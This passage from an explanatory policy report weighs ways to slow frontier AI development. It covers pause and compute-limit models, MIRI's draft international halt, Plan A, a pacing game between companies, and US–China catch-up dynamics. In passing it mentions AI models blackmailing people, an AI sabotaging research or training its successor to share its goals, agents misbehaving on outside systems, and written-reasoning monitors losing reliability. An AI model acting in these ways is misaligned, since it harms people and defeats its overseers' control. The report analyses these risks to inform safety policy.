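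The model starts from a guess that a year of delay would greatly reduce the risk, so it can't confirm that claim, but it can show how much the results depend on the guess. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same method would give less than half the productivity. With the same ceiling, the minimum would then be about 32 months, so no plan could keep both promises.

The 75% figure matters less for whether the promises are possible, because Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to the risk at full speed, so a lower starting risk doesn't change the required productivity. Many people do put the risk much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10%. A delay that removes most of a 5% risk is worth far less than one that removes most of a 75% risk, so the case for accepting its drawbacks is weaker.

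Better evidence about productivity would be valuable, because raising the lower bound from 0.69 to 1 reduces the five-year cost to customers from 13% to 4.1%. Researchers can't measure catastrophe rates directly, but they could record how much a known amount of work reduces a particular kind of misbehaviour, then check whether the benefit lasts in the next model. Kutasov and colleagues did part of this when they compared ways of training Claude not to blackmail people. It would be harder to work out what a lower rate of blackmail implies about the rate of catastrophe.

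### When early knowledge does not carry over

The calculations so far assume that what researchers learn from early models protects fully against later ones. Gan also considers the case where half of that knowledge stops being useful by the end of the takeoff period. In that case, the plan to learn first and then repeat the path needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity, up from 0.69 times, so even a regulator that was sure of the fitted value could no longer rely on the plan.

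Losing knowledge can also change the best time to learn. In the next table, a lab pauses capabilities research once, for 12 months, and moves the freed compute to safety. It then resumes its original path. The full-speed risk is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research as AI improves | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
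|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, the gain is 3 percentage points. The lab gives up protection during the months it waits, and by the time it pauses, a more dangerous model is in use.

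The risk ceiling can also limit when a pause can start. With the technology in the last row and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 would keep the promise. If it started earlier, researchers would know too little about the final models, and if it started later, the lab would already have broken the ceiling.

These results support starting principled work early, provided its conclusions also apply to later models. About three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months of full-speed development, so a safety method's value depends mostly on how well it works then. A partial method that removes 10% of the hazard today but later loses half its effect works about as well on the final models as a principled method that removes 5% throughout. Reading a model's written reasoning is one such partial method, since it has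 become less reliable as models have improved.

A theory can also fail to carry over, since a proof about one way of building AI may be useless if developers adopt another. What matters in Gan's model is whether knowledge lasts, and a method's theoretical basis is only one reason to expect that it will. Researchers should therefore do lasting work first and leave work that depends on the details of a particular AI model until that model exists.

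Amodei argued that 2023 was too early for a pause. In Gan's terms, this is an argument that research productivity would rise, which is a good reason to postpone research only if its results would not last. But Gan tests only a threefold rise and starts from AI that can already automate software engineering. If some research was almost impossible with the models of 2023, it was right to postpone it.

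### What different rules do with the same year

Gan also compares rules that each use a 12-month delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the chance of catastrophe, which is 75% at full speed. A negative number means the rule makes catastrophe more likely. Gan adjusts each rule separately in every column so that it uses exactly 12 months.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of that productivity | Productivity triples as AI improves | Half of knowledge lost |
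|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits, with 25% for safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 | 41.9 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 | −0.1 |
| Risk ceiling, slowing only when necessary | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 | −1.9 |

How much a pause helps depends heavily on what companies do with the freed compute. In the first column, a pause is more than four times as effective when the compute goes to safety research as when it goes to customers. Larsen and Dean's cap sends some to both. In their example, customers' share of compute rises by 32 percentage points, and the share for research other than capabilities rises by 7. By Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5% to 11% speeds up learning by about a quarter, and raising it from 5% to 25%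 speeds it up by about 60%. A cap combined with a minimum for safety research should therefore achieve more than a cap alone.

The model-use lag does badly because it adds most of its time late, when each month with the newest model is most dangerous. The AI Futures Project most wants extra time in that same period, and its argument depends on late research being much more productive. Tripling that productivity improves the lag's result, but the lag still does less than a third as well as compute limits. However, the worked model omits one of the lag's main benefits because it doesn't include an AI sabotaging research or training its successor to share its goals.

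The risk ceiling is the most sensitive to timing. In the first column, the lab develops AI at full speed until its hazard reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there. Its chance of catastrophe is still about 64%, compared with 8% for the lab that spends 7.5 months on safety first under the same ceiling. Both labs stay within the ceiling every month, but the one that puts off safety work spends far longer close to it. A monthly ceiling of 0.0492 would permit a total risk of 77% over 30 months, so regulators should also limit the total.

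If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe, because people live longer with each unsafe model. Compute limits raise it by 5.4 percentage points and the model-use lag by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the lab resumes with more compute and spends less time at the dangerous levels. That result assumes that moving twice as fast is no more dangerous per step, but Belrose's warning about a sudden jump after a pause is a reason to doubt that assumption.

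### Who gives up the compute

More compute for safety has to come from either serving customers or capabilities research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines which option sacrifices less. Taking compute from capabilities research delays the better models that customers would eventually get. It also delays when the lab finishes that research and can use the chips to serve customers.

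Whether the regulator should take compute only from customers or also from capabilities research depends on how much of the lab's compute could serve customers once the takeoff period is over. If that share is above 63.5%, delay harms customers more than taking compute from them now. If it is lower, some of the compute should come from capabilities research too. The threshold rises as the regulator asks customers to give up more, because each further cut takes compute they value more.

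When the compute for extra safety work comes from customer services, the lab should do most of that work early. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger, and customers lose less because the models are not yet very good. In the baseline case, customers give up about 2 months' worth of services during the takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate. This part of the benefit requires no slowdown, since no capability arrives late. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 additional percentage point at this budget.

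Actual spending may favour taking compute from capabilities research instead. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that once capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the better source to draw from, even if customers could use all the compute this frees, because a lab that devotes so much to research can give up some of it without losing much time. This supports Larsen and Dean's decision to take compute from capabilities research, although their plan gives most of it to customers.

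The companion paper also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before it knows how productive safety research is. The exception is when safety research also advances capabilities, because a rule meant to fund safety then speeds up development and changes what customers lose. Audited disclosures would help regulators learn how often this happens, since auditors would examine what projects labelled as safety research produce.

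## A multi-year international halt

Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year that their compute cap might gain to set up something more durable. Their two candidates are Plan A, from their own organisation, and Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Either plan would hold back the most capable AI for years, which might be long enough for serial research to finish.

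In November 2025, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft of such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building it until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

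### Limits on training, chips and research

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both the US and China must approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
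| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the halt would allow. People could keep using existing models of that size, but nobody could train new ones.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small group could not easily break the ban secretly. At the declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the operators' reported work. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.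 The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because very few companies can make them.

A limit on training would not hold for long by itself. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After four more years at that rate, 16 chips could do in nine days what takes them two years now. So the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on spreading a training run across many small sites. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this practical.

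They acknowledge that the political will for all this does not exist, and sketch six stages that could lead up to it. The US and China would start by making a joint declaration and sharing some information. They would then tell each other about large training runs in advance, and later negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. In the last two, the world would work out how to build superintelligence safely and then build it.

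The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters first. If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, others could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement for the models of 2025, which did not obviously seem able to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. Controlling training was therefore enough. They warn that once models can do much of the work of AI research, the coalition would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive and harder to check. Anthropic has since met its own threshold for automated AI research, so an agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to be stricter than the draft.

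### Which safety research could continue

Most work on partial methods could continue. For example, the largest dataset in Kutasov and colleagues' comparison of ways to stop Claude from blackmailing people had 85 million tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on it would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is about 1/200 of the threshold for approval. Researchers could also test existing models, study their internals and improve monitoring. Theorists could continue much as before, unless their theory showed how to build more capable AI.

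The rules would most restrict safety methods that require a new kind of model. LawZero wants to train Scientist AI from scratch. Training it at frontier scale would exceed the upper limit, and even a mid-sized version would need its training technique added to the approved list. If Scientist AI proved as capable as ordinary models, officials might also class it as banned research on general-purpose AI. Model designs that make neurons easier to read would face the same risk, since Cammarata found that ordinary design improvements also made neurons easier to read.

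The coalition's technical body could exempt safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe, even above the upper limit, but either the US or China could veto an exemption. Whether the most principled work continued would therefore depend on how officials used these powers. Negotiators who want a halt to produce better-founded methods should name projects that develop such methods in the agreement and reserve compute for them.

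### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, and leave the details open:

- Alignment researchers have a record of solving problems successfully over several years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A single, internationally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

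World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. Since nobody knows how difficult alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem proved easier.

The conditions are sensible but hard to meet during the halt. Researchers could succeed repeatedly with permitted models and still not know whether their methods work on much more capable ones. They could find out through a monitored project that builds slightly stronger models one at a time, but leaders would have to let it start before the evidence was complete. Biologists similarly had to lift their own ban before anyone could test the danger they feared.

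Changing the agreement would also require the consent of both the US and China. This would prevent either government from ending the halt early on its own, but it would also let either one prolong a halt that was no longer needed. The draft calls for a review conference every three years. It would be stronger if it also specified what evidence would justify raising the training limits, and by how much.

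### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
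|---|---|---|
| When it starts | As soon as governments agree | Agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 |
| Most capable AI allowed | Existing models, and new ones below the training limit | AI at the level of top human experts |
| Capabilities research | Banned or closely controlled | Open to the other side's view |
| Checks | Declared facilities, tracked chips, interviews with researchers | Declared compute, chip counts, audited data centres |
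| Length | Until the conditions are met, possibly decades | Development restarts in 2040 |

Plan A would give safety researchers far better models to study, and perhaps to work with. Scher and colleagues do not want to depend on that because, they argue, the first AIs able to do alignment research may not be trustworthy or good enough to solve the problem quickly. Under Plan A, people would also live for five years alongside AI as capable as the best human experts. In the terms of Gan's earlier model, the plan accepts more state hazard in return for more productive safety research.

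A restart date set in advance lets everyone prepare, but the science might not be ready by then. MIRI's conditions avoid that problem, but governments may lose patience with a halt that has no foreseeable end.

Both plans depend on an agreement between the US and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes a joint regulatory regime as the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, this agreement comes before any serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project has since said that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and then seek an international agreement.

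### When companies would slow down without government

Any slowdown will fail if the participants gain more by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a game in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* to study when two companies would pace themselves without government. At every moment, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than full speed.

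A disaster cannot happen while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either company goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the chance of one at any moment may rise as AI gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Each company's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a lower rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both stay exactly at the safety threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger. In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is above the threshold. Pacing together is then worth at least as much to each company as racing together if

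λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing. If racing would increase profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing gives up 10 percentage points of growth. The companies then prefer pacing only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 10% a year. If safety advanced at nine tenths of full speed, that threshold would fall to 2%.

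The companies may race even when both would do better by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that they race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable, because each company paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. Racing stops being stable only when the danger is high. Faster safety progress and more patience about profits make pacing more likely, but even safety progress at almost full speed does not rule out a race.

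The danger in this game depends only on the more capable company, so a company that is behind cannot reduce it by slowing down. Under the pacing strategy, the company that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits. Anthropic's 14-day trial has a similar effect.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If companies can hide their internal models until release, one can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Outside evaluators could therefore make a voluntary slowdown more stable by reporting what companies have built, as well as checking whether it is safe.

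The companies in the game care only about losing their own profits. In the example above, they would race despite a 5% yearly chance of a disaster that might kill everyone. This is a strong argument for government action, because voluntary pacing may begin only when the danger is far above what the public would accept. The game also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, so it cannot show how much they would gain by spending more on safety research.

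### Why agreements have a clock

Governments can inspect each other and threaten to resume the race if they find cheating. But Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the longer a pause lasts, the less time governments have to respond to cheating.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because there is less left to pick up as the gap closes.

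If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. If compute grows as in Gan's earlier model, a country that secretly resumed research could do it twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. Because extra compute does not speed up diffusion, catch-up time falls only by about half over the two years, even though research could go four times as fast.

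A shorter catch-up time makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't discovered in time, and 1 if it is discovered in time and the race resumes. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than the payoff from complying. As the catch-up time falls, inspectors need more intensive monitoring to keep that chance at 32%. After month 18.9, the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

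Requiring matched safety research could make the agreement last longer. The follower would have to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors would check that it did. This makes complying safer, though it does not slow down a country that cheats. Gan calculates that matched research would cut the chance of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the risk in the payoff example raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay for more monitoring, so the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would help more, extending the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would make it impossible from the start.

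The dates themselves deserve little trust, because no evidence supports the payoffs. When Gan instead uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, resuming the race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead, so its threat to respond is not credible.

The conclusion that response time is shrinking is more reliable, since it follows from the growth of compute. This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose five-year pause is much longer than any of these agreements. A possible remedy in MIRI's draft is to let the coalition limit how many AI chips factories make each year. The catch-up time would stop falling if compute stopped growing.

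### Whether the United States can afford to slow down first

An agreement may take years to negotiate, so the US also has to consider what would happen if it slowed down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped completely, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a one-sided slowdown does not work. However, it cites a poll which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

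Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that the US has enough of a lead to slow down without stopping. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a gap that would take years to close. A leading US company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The US company could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

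The US could also put far more AI to work than China. If China spent half its compute on research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. Parrack adds that slowing down may have a smaller downside than it seems, because racing causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months because of failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems.

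Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its compute while American companies could not, export controls on chips might fail, or the US might lose its lead by accident.

The most serious risk for a company that slows down is that China pools its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, and that China already has enough to match the largest American training runs. If one US company had a fifth of all American compute, it would have 1.8 times as much as the whole of China, so its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as a pooled Chinese programme's. The company could still slow down, but by much less. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, which China would find harder to assemble.

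Export controls are essential to Parrack's argument because the compute advantage depends on them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total compute capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. Anthropic describes a 2028 scenario in which the US leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up.

The leader is more likely to lose its lead by accident through theft than through slow research. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead if it keeps just 0.85% of its compute in capabilities research. But Parrack acknowledges that the lead is worth little if China can steal a model's weights, and that companies are not on track to protect them from a state. Slowing down would give companies time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project adds that it would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal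 would be less advanced.

How the US slows down also matters. Gan estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The estimate falls to 41% if the US follows a rule that gives 5% of its compute to capabilities research and 25% to safety. But it rises to 97% under a monthly risk ceiling, even though the ceiling reduced the danger when Gan considered one country alone. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, so the follower has time to build AI that is just as capable but less safe.

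A large American advantage may also make an agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Gan's model supports this concern: if the leader would win 55% of the control in a renewed race, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. But giving China more compute would not solve the problem, because a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

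Parrack's argument therefore supports slowing down at home while diplomats negotiate, but it does not show that the US could safely stop for years by itself.

### The risks of a long halt

The longer a halt lasts, the more chances someone has to cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find data centres with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A few researchers with ordinary computers might also find a way to build AI that needs far less compute, and inspectors could easily miss them.

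The draft agreement allows surprise inspections of suspicious sites only if every member of the coalition's council agrees. The first members would be the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. A refusal would look suspicious, but suspicion may not justify ending the agreement, let alone bombing a nuclear power. Negotiators could fix this weakness by removing the inspected country's veto.

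Leaders who suspect a secret project would have two bad options: keep to the agreement and risk letting a rival build superintelligence first, or abandon it and race to build superintelligence themselves.

A halt could also be followed by a much faster race than the one it stopped. If compute kept doubling every six months during a five-year pause, companies would have about 1,000 times as much by the end, and Gan's takeoff period would last about one month instead of 18. Compute would probably grow more slowly, because companies would have less reason to buy chips, but the risk would remain. An agreement should therefore limit both the growth of compute during the halt and the speed of development after it.

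Governments might abuse the powers they need to enforce the halt, such as the power to track researchers and control data centres. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

The world would also give up some of what AI could do. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using existing models and encourages AI for specific purposes such as medicine. But had it taken effect when published, it would have prevented the training of both the models that proved the Unique Games Conjecture in 2026 and the models that broke into Hugging Face. Plan A gives up less, because AI keeps improving until 2035. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans still do paid work by 2035.

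A long halt would leave people exposed to other dangers that safe superintelligence might remove. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year, which would add up to about 2% over a 20-year halt. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. A halt that removed most of that 10% would be worth the added risk from other causes, but one that collapsed after three years and ended in a one-month race might not be.
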